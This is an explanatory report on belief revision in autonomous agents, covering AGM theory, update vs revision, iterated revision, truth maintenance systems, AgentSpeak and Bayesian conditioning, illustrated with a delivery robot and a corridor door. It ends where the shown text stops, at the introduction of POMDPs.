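# Belief revision in autonomous agents and the transparency of their belief states

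## What is a belief state in a machine?

Belief revision is the process of changing what one takes to be true when new information arrives. Philosophers have thought about it since antiquity, but it became a research field of its own in the mid-1980s, when work on the logic of belief and work on computer databases came together, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). It now also concerns the builders of autonomous agents, which are systems that take in observations, keep some picture of their situation and choose actions without step-by-step human direction. That picture is the agent's belief state, which is everything it currently takes to be true or likely. Belief revision matters in practice because an agent reasons and decides from its beliefs, which can be hard to obtain, and some of them will turn out to be wrong, as Konieczny explains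 in *Dynamics of Beliefs*, a survey of the logical work.

A delivery robot in an office building has a parcel for a room at the end of a corridor, and there is a door across the corridor just before the room. The trip down the corridor takes one minute if the door is open. If the door is shut, the robot must come back and take the lift, and the whole trip takes four minutes. Going by the lift from the start takes two minutes. The robot must choose a route before it can see the door well.

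### Four forms of the same belief

The robot could store its belief as the sentence "The corridor door is open" in a database. Logicians usually work with beliefs in this form. In their standard model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a belief state is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. If the database also holds "If the corridor door is open, the short route is clear", then the robot counts as believing that the short route is clear, even if no one entered that sentence. No real reasoner draws every conclusion that follows from its beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi answered that the set lists what an agent is committed to believing, which is more than it actually believes.

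A database either contains a sentence or doesn't, which is awkward for a robot that can't see clearly whether a door is open. The robot could instead hold a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the short route takes 1 minute if the door is open and 4 if it is closed, while the lift takes 2. With a credence of 0.8 that the door is open, the short route takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 minutes on average, so the robot should try the door. At 0.6, the average is 2.2 minutes, so the robot should take the lift. The two options take the same average time at a credence of two thirds.

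A third option is a line of ordinary English in a memory file, such as "09:40. Corridor door open." *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes agents of this kind, which consist of a language model inside a larger program that keeps written records. Its main example is a set of characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town, Smallville. The program writes each character's observations into a "memory stream", and the language model scores the entries for importance, picks out the relevant ones, and drafts a plan for the day. A line in such a file looks just like the database sentence, but no logic governs it. The file can hold "door open" and "door shut" a few lines apart, and only the language model's reading of the two can resolve the conflict.

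The belief might also exist only as a pattern of numbers inside the language model. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. Repeating this step produces sentences. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) explains the machinery plainly, and three parts of it matter here.

The weights are the model's long-term settings. In training, the developers' software repeatedly gives the model the beginning of an existing text, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Once people start using the model, the weights normally stay fixed. The context is the text the model receives when it answers, including the conversation so far. The activations are the numbers the model computes from the context to produce an answer,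 and they belong only to that computation. The model turns each word into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. At each layer, the list for one word picks up information from the words before it.

The robot's training may well have left in its weights the information that office doors tend to stand open during working hours, but it cannot have left there the fact that this door was open at 09:40 today. That fact has to arrive through the context, from a camera or a memory file, and it then shapes the activations. Goldstein and Levinstein connect this with an old distinction between the beliefs a person has stored and those active in the mind at a given moment. On this view, weights would hold the stored beliefs and activations the active ones. An agent of this sort therefore ordinarily revises its belief about a door without any change in its weights, and the revision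 is lost with the context unless something records it.

### Revision, update and contraction

Suppose the robot believes that the door is open, and then one of three things happens.

It gets a clear view and sees that the door is shut, and has been all morning; the earlier report was a mistake. Correcting the belief is revision: changing beliefs because new information about an unchanged situation conflicts with them. Or the earlier report was right, and a minute ago somebody shut the door. Then the robot needs an update: changing beliefs because the situation itself has changed. Or a technician reports that the picture of the open door came from a camera on another floor. The robot now has no reason to think the door open and none to think it shut. Dropping the belief without adopting its opposite is contraction. (Logicians have a further term, expansion, for adding a belief and removing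 nothing.)

Revision and update both leave the robot believing that the door is shut, but Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* that the distinction is fundamental, and that rules designed for revision need drastic changes before they can describe update. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a book and a magazine on a table, and the same reasoning applies to doors. The robot might know that exactly one of two doors, east and west, is open. If it learns that the east door was the open one (revision), it should conclude that the west door is shut. If it learns instead that someone has just opened the east door (update), it should conclude nothing about the west door, which may have been the open one all along.

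Konieczny describes the mechanism behind the two answers. The robot starts with two possible situations, "east open, west shut" and "east shut, west open". Revision selects among these situations, so the news that the east door is open rules out the second. Update instead changes each situation to fit the news. "East open, west shut" stays as it is, "east shut, west open" becomes "both open", and the robot still has two possibilities. A robot that revises when it should update will therefore be wrongly certain that the west door is shut, even though the news was only about the east door. Much writing on language models uses "update" for any change of belief, which hides this difference.

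### Machines with a place marked "beliefs"

The belief state is easy to find in belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, because their designers built a component for it. The design grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning. A BDI delivery robot, for example, stores beliefs (the door is open), desires (deliver the parcel by ten) and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to (take the corridor). This commitment saves it from weighing every option again at each step. It continues down the corridor until something, such as a changed belief about the door, gives it a reason to reconsider. Rao and Georgeff (1995) aimed to connect the theory of such agents to working software, and described OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. "Belief" in OASIS was the name of a component that an engineer could open and read, so it made little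 practical difference whether the system "really" believed anything about an aeroplane.

### Does a language model believe anything?

Developers do not build a belief component into language models. If a model has beliefs, it acquired them in training, and philosophers disagree about what it would take for a model to have them.

Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended representational accounts, on which believing that the door is open requires an inner state that represents the door as open and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models meet much of this requirement. The evidence they favour most is a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from Othello games. A simple classifier could tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, although the model had never received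 a description of the board. Establishing whether such a pattern amounts to a belief requires further tests, including a test of whether the model uses it.

Dispositional accounts put less weight on a system's internal structure. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. The robot believes that the door is open if, wanting to deliver the parcel, it heads for the door, plans no detour, answers "open" when asked, and so on. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold a similar view: a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer makes good sense of what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that agents like the Smallville characters have beliefs on either account, and that the best candidate for the belief is a sentence in the memory stream. They also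 describe Eric Schwitzgebel's stricter version, which counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of believing. On that version, a machine without experience would be a borderline believer at most.

One objection to attributing beliefs to a language model is that it only predicts text. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) develops this objection carefully. When a person is asked which country lies south of Rwanda, the answer "Burundi" draws on a world that person can check. A bare language model is really being asked which words are likely to follow the question. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely continuation does not amount to knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" does not amount to knowing any fact about twinkling.

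This objection is more convincing as a warning than as a proof. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that predicting text well may require representing what the text is about; a model that tracks the Othello board will make better guesses about the next move. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, add that explaining a model by its inner workings does not prevent an explanation in terms of beliefs from also being useful. Shanahan did not mean the objection to cover every system that contains a language model. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes a series of systems, from the bare model through chatbots and models that take in images or run code, up to robots with cameras. The word "belief" needs fewer caveats at each step. For Shanahan, the word is most at home when someone asks whether a pot is full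 and someone else walks over, looks, and speaks or acts differently as a result. Unlike a chatbot, the delivery robot can check a door in this way.

The harder problem for the view that machines have beliefs is instability. A language model may answer differently when a question is slightly rephrased, and Goldstein and Levinstein call this potentially the most serious threat to their case. If the robot says "open" to one wording and "shut" to another, there may be no single answer that it believes.

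*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) directly tests whether a single hidden degree of belief can predict a model's answers to different prompts about the same case. Smolin and Wilder gave a range of models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For each case, they inferred one number, the degree of belief, from a model's answers to some of the prompts and used it to predict the remaining answers. They required the chance of a given decision to rise steadily with the inferred belief, because a single number can encode any behaviour if the link between the two is flexible enough. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases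 correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Allowing a second hidden number brought no detectable gain. The predictions were much worse for weaker models.

So instability seems to be mostly a problem with weaker models, at least for yes-or-no questions like these. For an interpretationist, that nearly settles the matter. A representationalist can still ask what the number corresponds to inside the model, which the experiment can't show because it measured only outputs.

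### When must a model's beliefs fit together?

Even if the robot's model has beliefs, the norm against contradictory beliefs, such as believing both that the door is open and that it is shut, may not apply to it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that this depends on how the developers trained the model. They call something irrational if it falls short of the norms of reason, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if those norms do not apply to it, as with a toaster.

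One argument against attributing beliefs to some language models starts from the premise that beliefs are supposed to be true. Someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant makes a mistake by believing they are, but not by imagining it. In a model fresh from training on text alone, internal states serve only to predict the text, and a false picture of the world that predicts it well serves that purpose. The text also constantly contradicts itself, so a model that learned it faithfully ought to reproduce the contradictions. The argument concludes that even if the model's states represent the world, they are not beliefs and need not be coherent.

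Most models in use are trained further, commonly on human ratings, which can reward true answers. Developers can also select the original text for its truth, or a camera can tie a model's states to its surroundings. The argument is that in each case, truth becomes part of what the internal states are for. Contradictory states then count as defective, because they cannot all be true. The argument is weakest for human ratings, which reward what the raters take to be true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for later work, but the gap is sizeable because a model could meet that standard with convincing answers, even false ones.

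The same reasoning extends to degrees of belief, once a model has any. Hofweber and colleagues propose to read them off the probabilities the model gives to its own next words. Ask "Is it the case that the door is open?", add up the probability of every way of saying yes, do the same for every way of saying no, and ignore the rest:

credence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to answering "yes", 0.2 to answering "no" and 0.2 to changing the subject, its credence in "yes" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. By design, this measure captures only what a model answers when asked, so it fails for a model that can lie.

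Credences should obey the laws of probability because those that break them are needlessly inaccurate. Suppose the robot has credence 0.7 that the door is open and 0.6 that it is shut. We can score each credence by its squared distance from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and add the two, so that lower is better. The robot scores 0.45 if the door is open and 0.65 if it is shut. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1, score better in both cases, at 0.405 and 0.605. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that whenever credences break the laws of probability, some set that obeys them is more accurate whatever the truth is. An agent that aims at truth therefore has reason to prefer that set.

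Hofweber and colleagues are more cautious about changes of belief over time. They hold that the norms for responding to evidence do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what evidence would be for a system that does not perceive, and because retraining or editing a model changes it from outside. These reasons are less persuasive for an agent than for a bare model. If a camera can make truth the standard for the robot's internal states, then what the camera shows seems to count as evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein also note that models adapt to examples and corrections within a conversation while their weights stay fixed. It seems fair to hold the whole robot, including its camera and memory file, to standards for revising its beliefs.

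### A working sense of "belief"

No theory of belief is generally accepted, but researchers still study beliefs in machines. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2021) grants that models may not believe things as people do, and studies how to detect and change their beliefs anyway. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's beliefs as its own model of what causes what. For example, if a robot's model includes a door's position causing a sensor's reading, the robot can stop trusting the reading when it learns that the sensor has jammed.

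In this report, an agent believes that the door is open if it has a state that represents the door as open, can be wrong about this, and guides what the agent does across a range of situations. A database entry, a credence, a line in a file or a pattern of activations can qualify, but a line that the agent never consults does not.

This sense of the word leaves open whether the robot has subjective experience, which patterns of activations meet the condition, and whose belief a given belief is. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's inferred beliefs shift while it reasons, so two running conversations with the same weights can come to differ. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines whether a model merely plays a character or has in some sense become it. If the robot is instructed to speak as a gloomy caretaker and says that the corridor door is shut, the belief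 might be the model's, the caretaker's, or nobody's.

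## How should an agent revise beliefs stored as statements?

Suppose the delivery robot stores its beliefs about the corridor door as statements. One is a rule that expresses its trust in the door sensor: "If the sensor reads 'closed', the door is closed." Another is the fact "The sensor reads 'closed'." The robot has concluded from these that the door is closed, and it is on its way to the lift when a person walks through the doorway without touching anything, so the door must have been open all along.

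The robot has to stop believing that the door is closed, but deleting that statement isn't enough, because the rule and the fact together still imply it. The robot also has to drop at least one of those two beliefs. The rule is false if the sensor is faulty, and the fact is false if the robot misread the sensor. The rule and the fact can't both be true if the door is open, but logic alone doesn't determine which to drop. When a conclusion needs all ten of a set of beliefs, dropping any one of them would block it.

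### The AGM postulates

The standard theory of belief revision, AGM, dates from 1985 and is named after its founders, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Two of them had earlier studied changes in legal codes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. AGM lists conditions, called postulates, that any rational revision should meet, but they do not determine which belief to drop.

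K is the agent's belief set, and Cn(K) is everything that follows from K. K + p is K after expansion by p, which adds p and its consequences and removes nothing. K ÷ p is K after contraction by p, K ∗ p is K after revision by p, and ¬p means "not p". The first six postulates below are basic, and the last two are supplementary.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The revised set contains everything that follows from it. |
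| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent believes the new information. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent adopts nothing beyond what its old beliefs and the new information jointly imply. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the new information contradicts nothing, the agent simply adds it. |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is consistent | The agent ends up without contradictions, unless the new information contradicts itself. |
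| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the information makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p & q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q together yields nothing that the agent wouldn't get by revising by p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p & q) | If q fits with the beliefs already revised by p, learning both together also yields nothing less. |

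These postulates give the robot little help when the person walks through the door. Vacuity applies only when new information contradicts none of the robot's beliefs. Inclusion rules nothing out here, because a contradiction implies every sentence and K + p therefore contains them all. The remaining postulates don't determine whether the robot should give up the rule or the fact, and they don't protect beliefs unrelated to the door. Jin and Thielscher (2006) point out in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* that an agent can satisfy all the AGM postulates and still discard every old belief whenever new information contradicts any of them. Such a robot would see someone walk through the door and forget which room the parcel was for. Logicians call this amnesic revision, and Hans Rott cited it as the reason it is "a pure myth" that AGM theory rests on a principle of minimal change.

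Doyle's *Rational Belief Revision* (1991) makes almost the opposite complaint, that theories of this kind set unnecessarily strong standards for correct revision and assume too much about the information available to guide it. Both complaints seem fair, because closure requires more reasoning than any machine can do, and no postulate in the list determines which old beliefs survive a conflict.

### Choosing what to give up

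The choice enters through contraction. The standard recipe for revision, known as the Levi identity after Isaac Levi, is

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To come to believe that the door is open, the robot first gives up its belief that the door is closed, which leaves it with no view either way. It then adds the belief that the door is open, which is a mechanical step. For the first step, the AGM founders proposed a method called partial meet contraction, which finds the largest subsets of K that don't imply the unwanted belief, selects the best of these, and keeps only the beliefs that all the selected subsets share.

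If we ignore the robot's other beliefs, there are two such subsets. One keeps the fact and loses the rule, so the robot believes that the sensor wrongly reads "closed". The other keeps the rule and loses the fact. Because the rule and the open door imply that the sensor does not read "closed", the robot concludes that it misread the display. A robot that ranks the two subsets equally will select both, and so lose the rule and the fact. Selecting every subset every time results in amnesic revision.

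Gärdenfors proposed to guide the selection by entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. The agent gives up its least entrenched beliefs first. Writing p < q for "p is less entrenched than q", and leaving aside the case where p is a logical truth, the definition is

q stays in K ÷ p exactly when q is in K and p < (p or q)

The "or" makes sense once we consider how each statement could be false. Let p be "The door is closed" and q be "The sensor reads 'closed'". The statement p could be false because the sensor is faulty or because the robot misread the display. "p or q" is false only if the robot misread the display. If misreading is more far-fetched than a sensor fault, then "p or q" is harder to give up than p, and the robot keeps its belief about the reading. The same calculation for the rule shows that the robot gives it up.

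Adam Grove proved in 1988 that this method is equivalent to one that is easier to picture. In that method, the agent ranks possible situations by how close they are to its current beliefs and, when it learns p, moves to the closest ones in which p is true.

Gärdenfors advised protecting beliefs with explanatory power, such as laws of nature, at the expense of single facts. This looks like bad advice for the robot. "The sensor is reliable" is the more law-like belief, but sensors fail often, while a robot that receives the reading over a wire will seldom misread it. The ordering has to come from somebody who knows about sensors. AGM theory thus replaces the question of which belief to drop with the question of which ordering to use, which can't be settled by logic either. This is still useful because a single ordering settles every possible conflict in advance and does so coherently.

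### Objections to the postulates

The most debated AGM postulate is Recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, which concerns contraction. It requires that an agent which gives up a belief and then readopts it gets all its old beliefs back. For example, suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. Later a reliable source tells them that she did have a child. Recovery requires them to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, even though their only source for this is the novel. Recovery sounds right in other cases, such as when a person loses and then regains the belief that there is a dollar in their pocket.

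The fault arises because the original belief set was logically closed, so it included "If Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter". Recovery keeps this sentence through the contraction, although it was there only because of the book. The defence of Recovery is that something has to prevent needless losses, and substitutes have fared badly. One milder-looking postulate turned out to imply Recovery. Another method, severe withdrawal, avoids Recovery but links unrelated beliefs. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then under severe withdrawal, giving up at least one of these beliefs forces her to give up the other.

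Success has drawn criticism because some reports shouldn't be believed. If a message tells the robot that the building has no ground floor, the robot should reject the message. Jin and Thielscher note that the AGM founders assumed from the start that new information is more reliable than old beliefs, so one reply is that the agent should decide whether to trust a report before it revises anything. In Makinson's "screened revision", for example, the agent rejects any input that conflicts with a protected core of beliefs before revising. In "selective revision", the agent may accept only part of the input. In "semi-revision", the agent makes no separate decision about trust. It adds the new statement and then restores consistency by removing the least valuable statements, which may include the new one. An agent that reads messages from strangers seems to need some filter of this kind.

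Unlimited logical closure is another problem. Levi replied that the belief set lists the agent's commitments, but this doesn't help an engineer who has to store the set. Closure also erases the difference between a belief the agent has reasons for and a by-product such as "Either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". The usual remedy is a belief base, a limited list of statements that the agent holds in their own right and uses to derive its other beliefs.

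The difference matters when beliefs change. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe believes each of these separately. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. They agree on everything until both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. A belief base records this difference directly, whereas AGM theory has to encode it in the ordering. Belief bases also avoid Recovery, since a sentence like the one about Cleopatra's children is not in the base and is lost when the belief it was derived from is removed.

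### Rules for a world that changes

The AGM postulates are rules for revision, and the earlier example of the east and west doors shows that one of them, Vacuity, fails for update. The news that someone has just opened the east door contradicts nothing the robot believes, so by Vacuity the robot should simply add it. The robot would then wrongly conclude that the west door is shut.

Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules for update therefore leave out Vacuity and instead require that updating "A or B" give the same result as updating A and B separately and joining the results with "or". *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* gives examples of updates, including a database command to raise an employee's salary by 5% and changes caused by a robot's own actions. Katsuno and Mendelzon also suggested attaching a time to each statement. "East door open at 09:00" conflicts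 with "Only the west door open at 09:00", but "East door open at 09:05" does not, so the agent can tell from the times whether to revise or update.

The rules for update are less settled than the AGM postulates. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) shows that this notion of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. *Propositional belief base update and minimal change* (Herzig and Rifi, 1999) compares update methods, finds only two satisfactory, and argues for rejecting two of the postulates. Part of the argument concerns news containing "or". If both doors are shut and the robot hears that someone has opened the east door or the west door, the smallest change that fits the news is that only one door is open, but the person may well have opened both.

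### Revising more than once

A robot revises its beliefs all day, and AGM theory covers only the first revision. The entrenchment ordering determines what the robot believes after the person walks through the door, but nothing determines the new ordering, which the robot needs for the next surprise. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, showed that the AGM postulates therefore permit improper responses to a sequence of observations. They proposed that revision should operate on a belief set together with its plausibility ordering. This richer state also fixes the agent's conditional beliefs, meaning what it would believe if it learned something else. They added four postulates:

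- DP1: If q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. A robot that hears "one of the doors is open" and then "the east door is open" ends up as if it had heard only the second, more specific report.
- DP2: If q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. A later report that contradicts an earlier one cancels it completely.
- DP3: If K ∗ q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q implies p. If learning q alone would lead the robot to believe p, learning p first must not spoil that.
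- DP4: If K ∗ q does not imply ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q does not imply ¬p. If learning q alone would not lead the robot to reject p, learning p first must not make it do so.

Learning p does not change the ranking among situations where p is true, or the ranking among situations where p is false. It may change how the two groups rank relative to each other, but only in favor of p.

In Darwiche and Pearl's best-known example, we see a strange animal that looks like a bird, so we believe that it is one. When it comes closer, we see that it is red. Then an expert examines it and tells us that it is a mammal. We should still believe that it is red, but under a method called natural revision we don't. Natural revision moves only the most plausible situations that fit the new information to the top of the ranking and leaves the order of the rest unchanged. Learning that the animal is red therefore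 promotes red birds but not red mammals, so we lose the belief that it is red when we learn that it isn't a bird.

Natural revision nevertheless satisfies all four of the new postulates. Jin and Thielscher concluded that another was needed, which they called Independence. It says that if learning q alone would not lead the agent to reject p, then an agent that has learned p should still believe it after learning q. Being a mammal is no reason to doubt that the animal is red, so the agent should still believe that it is red. A method called lexicographic revision also preserves this belief, by ranking every situation that fits the latest report above every situation that doesn't. That is reasonable only if the agent fully trusts each new report, which a robot with a doubtful sensor should not do.

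Opinions still differ on the DP postulates. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* endorses DP3 and DP4 but not the whole set. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) studies agents that act as well as observe, and its method always satisfies all four postulates when the agent only observes.

### Storing the reason for each belief

The robot can use an ordering to choose which belief to drop, but not to explain to a person why it took the lift. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (TMS) was built around a record of the reasons for each belief. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, traces the idea to Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The thesis describes a separate module that maintains the beliefs of a larger program, called the problem solver. The problem solver draws conclusions, and the TMS stores each one with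 its justification and works out what the program should currently believe.

Every statement in a TMS is either "in", meaning believed, or "out", meaning not believed, which is different from believing its opposite. A justification has two lists: the statements that must be in for it to hold, and the statements that must be out. The second list lets the program assume things until it has evidence against them. With the door, the process goes like this:

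1. "The sensor is reliable" is in because "The sensor is faulty" is out. This makes it an assumption.
2. "The sensor reads 'closed'" is in as an observation and needs no further support.
3. "The door is closed" is in because both of those statements are in. "The lift is the quickest route" is in because "The door is closed" is in.
4. The robot sees the person walk through, so "The door is open" comes in. The problem solver tells the TMS that the door can't be both open and closed.
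5. The TMS follows the justifications back from the contradiction to the assumptions beneath it. Here there is only one, the sensor's reliability. The TMS adds a justification for "The sensor is faulty".
6. "The sensor is faulty" comes in, so "The sensor is reliable" goes out, then "The door is closed", and then "The lift is the quickest route".

The retraction removes only the beliefs that depended on the sensor. If the robot had had another good reason to take the lift, such as a wet floor in the corridor, it would still believe it should take the lift. The system also keeps the old justifications, so if the sensor turns out to be sound, it can restore those beliefs without repeating the reasoning. Researchers now test whether language models can likewise drop conclusions that depended on withdrawn evidence.

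The justifications can also be shown to a person. Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, recommended using recorded reasons to explain the actions of "responsible" programs. An operator can ask why the robot went to the lift and trace the justifications back to the reading and the assumption about the sensor. However, the explanation depends on the accuracy of the problem solver's reports. The TMS treats each statement as a symbol without internal structure and cannot check whether a justification makes sense or whether the problem solver reached its conclusion in some other way.

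### Keeping rival pictures side by side

Doyle's system maintains one consistent set of beliefs at a time. When a contradiction appears, it has to choose an assumption to give up, and the program can't easily compare the old and new sets or go back to the old one. This was a serious handicap in the work described in *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986). One of de Kleer's programs looked for faults in electronic circuits by assuming that each component worked, predicting the circuit's behaviour, and using any conflict with the measurements to narrow down which component had failed. A program like this needs to hold conflicting assumptions at the same time.

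The assumption-based version labels each statement with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it can be derived. Let A be "The sensor is reliable", B "The camera is reliable" and C "The map is correct". "The door is closed" then has the label {A}, and "The door is open" has the label {B}. "The short route leads to the room" needs the open door and the map, so its label is {B, C}. The robot can't accept both A and B, so the system records {A, B} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that can't all be true, and deletes nothing. To find out whether a statement holds under given assumptions, the system checks whether they include all the members of one of the sets in the statement's label.

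De Kleer's own example shows how the system computes a label. Suppose "x + y = 1" holds under {A, B} or {B, C, D}, "x = 1" holds under {A, C} or {D, E}, and {A, B, E} is a nogood. The two equations together imply that y = 0. Taking one set from each label and merging them gives four candidates:

- {A, B, C} stays.
- {A, B, D, E} goes, because it contains the nogood {A, B, E}.
- {A, B, C, D} goes, because {A, B, C} already suffices.
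- {B, C, D, E} stays.

The label of "y = 0" is therefore {A, B, C} or {B, C, D, E}. An operator can read from it every minimal set of assumptions that supports the conclusion, without following a chain of reasoning.

De Kleer argued that the method remains practical even with 1,000 assumptions, although n assumptions have 2ⁿ possible combinations. Small nogoods rule out most combinations at once, and only a contrived problem would force the system to go through them all. De Kleer conceded that the design suits tasks that need many solutions, and that it does extra work when a program needs only one. The delivery robot needs one route, so Doyle's version might suit it better. Removing a justification outright also takes a lot of computation, because the system may have to rebuild its list of nogoods. The recommended method is to attach an extra assumption to any justification that might later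 fail, and to reject that assumption when the justification fails.

### Belief revision in a working agent language

Twenty years after the AGM paper, agent programmers still mostly had to keep beliefs consistent by hand. AgentSpeak is a language for programming belief-desire-intention agents, and Jason is a widely used program for running it. A Jason agent adds beliefs from its sensors, from messages and from its own plans. The standard version did not check any of them for consistency, so the belief base could hold "door open" and "door not open" at once. *Automating Belief Revision for AgentSpeak*, by Alechina, Bordini and colleagues, calls the lack of checking understandable because the known methods were so slow. Checking a set of statements for consistency in full classical logic is computationally hard, even for a finite belief base, and revision requires it repeatedly.

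One solution is to restrict the agent's logic. The belief base contains only simple facts and their negations, and the agent reasons only by applying "if these, then that" rules, which in AgentSpeak are mostly plans. The agent stores each derived belief with the beliefs that supported it, much as a TMS does, and marks the least preferred belief in each list of supports. To give up a belief, the agent removes it and gives up the marked belief in each of its lists of supports, repeating the process for every belief it gives up. To revise, it adds the new belief, applies all matching plans, and gives up the less preferred belief in each contradictory pair it finds.

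The agent ranks a justification by its weakest support and a belief by its best justification. By default it prefers what it has perceived to what others have told it, and newer information to older, but the programmer can substitute another ordering. Contraction takes time proportional to kr + n, where n is the number of beliefs in the base, r the number of plans and k the length of the longest list of supports. Computing the preferences adds little time.

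Relative to its weaker logic, the algorithm satisfies all the basic AGM postulates for contraction except Recovery, and all those for revision except Success. Success fails because the new belief may itself be the less preferred member of a contradictory pair. These two postulates have the most critics, so it is hard to count either failure as a loss.

Alechina and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that buys shares. Another agent reports that a company's sales are up. Since the buyer trusts the source and believes the company is well managed, it concludes that the shares are good to buy. Then an authenticated news service, which counts as perception, reports a jump in a rival's share price, and the buyer concludes from this that the shares are not good to buy. It drops the first conclusion because that one rests on hearsay.

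Next, suppose that the company fires a crooked chief executive and the buyer stops believing that the company was well managed. If "good to buy" is still in the base and has no other support, whether the buyer keeps it depends on the programmer's choice of style. In the reason-maintenance style, which follows Doyle, the buyer drops the belief because its support is gone, while in the coherence style, which follows AGM theory, the buyer keeps it because nothing contradicts it. The first style is clearly better for shares, and it is hard to see why a delivery robot should keep a belief about a door after losing its only reason for it.

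The algorithm changes only beliefs. If the robot has committed to taking the lift and then learns that the door is open, its belief changes but its intention remains, unless the programmer has written a plan that drops the intention when the robot loses the belief.

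## How should an agent revise beliefs stored as probabilities?

A robot that stores statements has to keep its trust in the door sensor or drop it. A robot that stores credences can trust the sensor to a degree. Suppose the sensor reads "closed" with probability 0.8 when the door is closed and 0.1 when it is open, and the robot starts with a credence of 0.5 that the door is closed. There are four possibilities:

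| | Sensor reads "closed" | Sensor reads "open" |
|---|---|---|
| Door closed | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Door open | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |

The sensor reads "closed". The robot sets the right-hand column to zero and scales up the left-hand column until it sums to 1, so its credence that the door is closed becomes 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these steps zeroing and rescaling, and the whole procedure conditionalization (conditioning, for short). Rescaling keeps the ratio between the surviving possibilities, here 8 to 1, because the reading fits both of them and gives no further reason to favour either. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the result is Bayes' rule:

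P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the credence before the evidence, known as the prior, and P(H | E) is the credence given the evidence.

The robot's second reading is "open". Its prior is now 0.889, so its new credence that the door is closed is (0.889 × 0.2) / (0.889 × 0.2 + 0.111 × 0.9) = 0.64. The readings would give the same result in the opposite order. Both affect the result, whereas under Darwiche and Pearl's second postulate a later report that contradicts an earlier one cancels it. The first reading has more effect than the second because this sensor rarely reads "closed" by mistake.

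### When the door can move

That calculation assumed that the door did not move between readings. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) begin *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* with a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes overshoots its turns and mistakes a corridor for a corner. They model its problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP lists the possible states of the world, the agent's actions, its possible observations and the rewards. It also gives two sets of probabilities: T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and O(s′, a, o), the chance of then observing o. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

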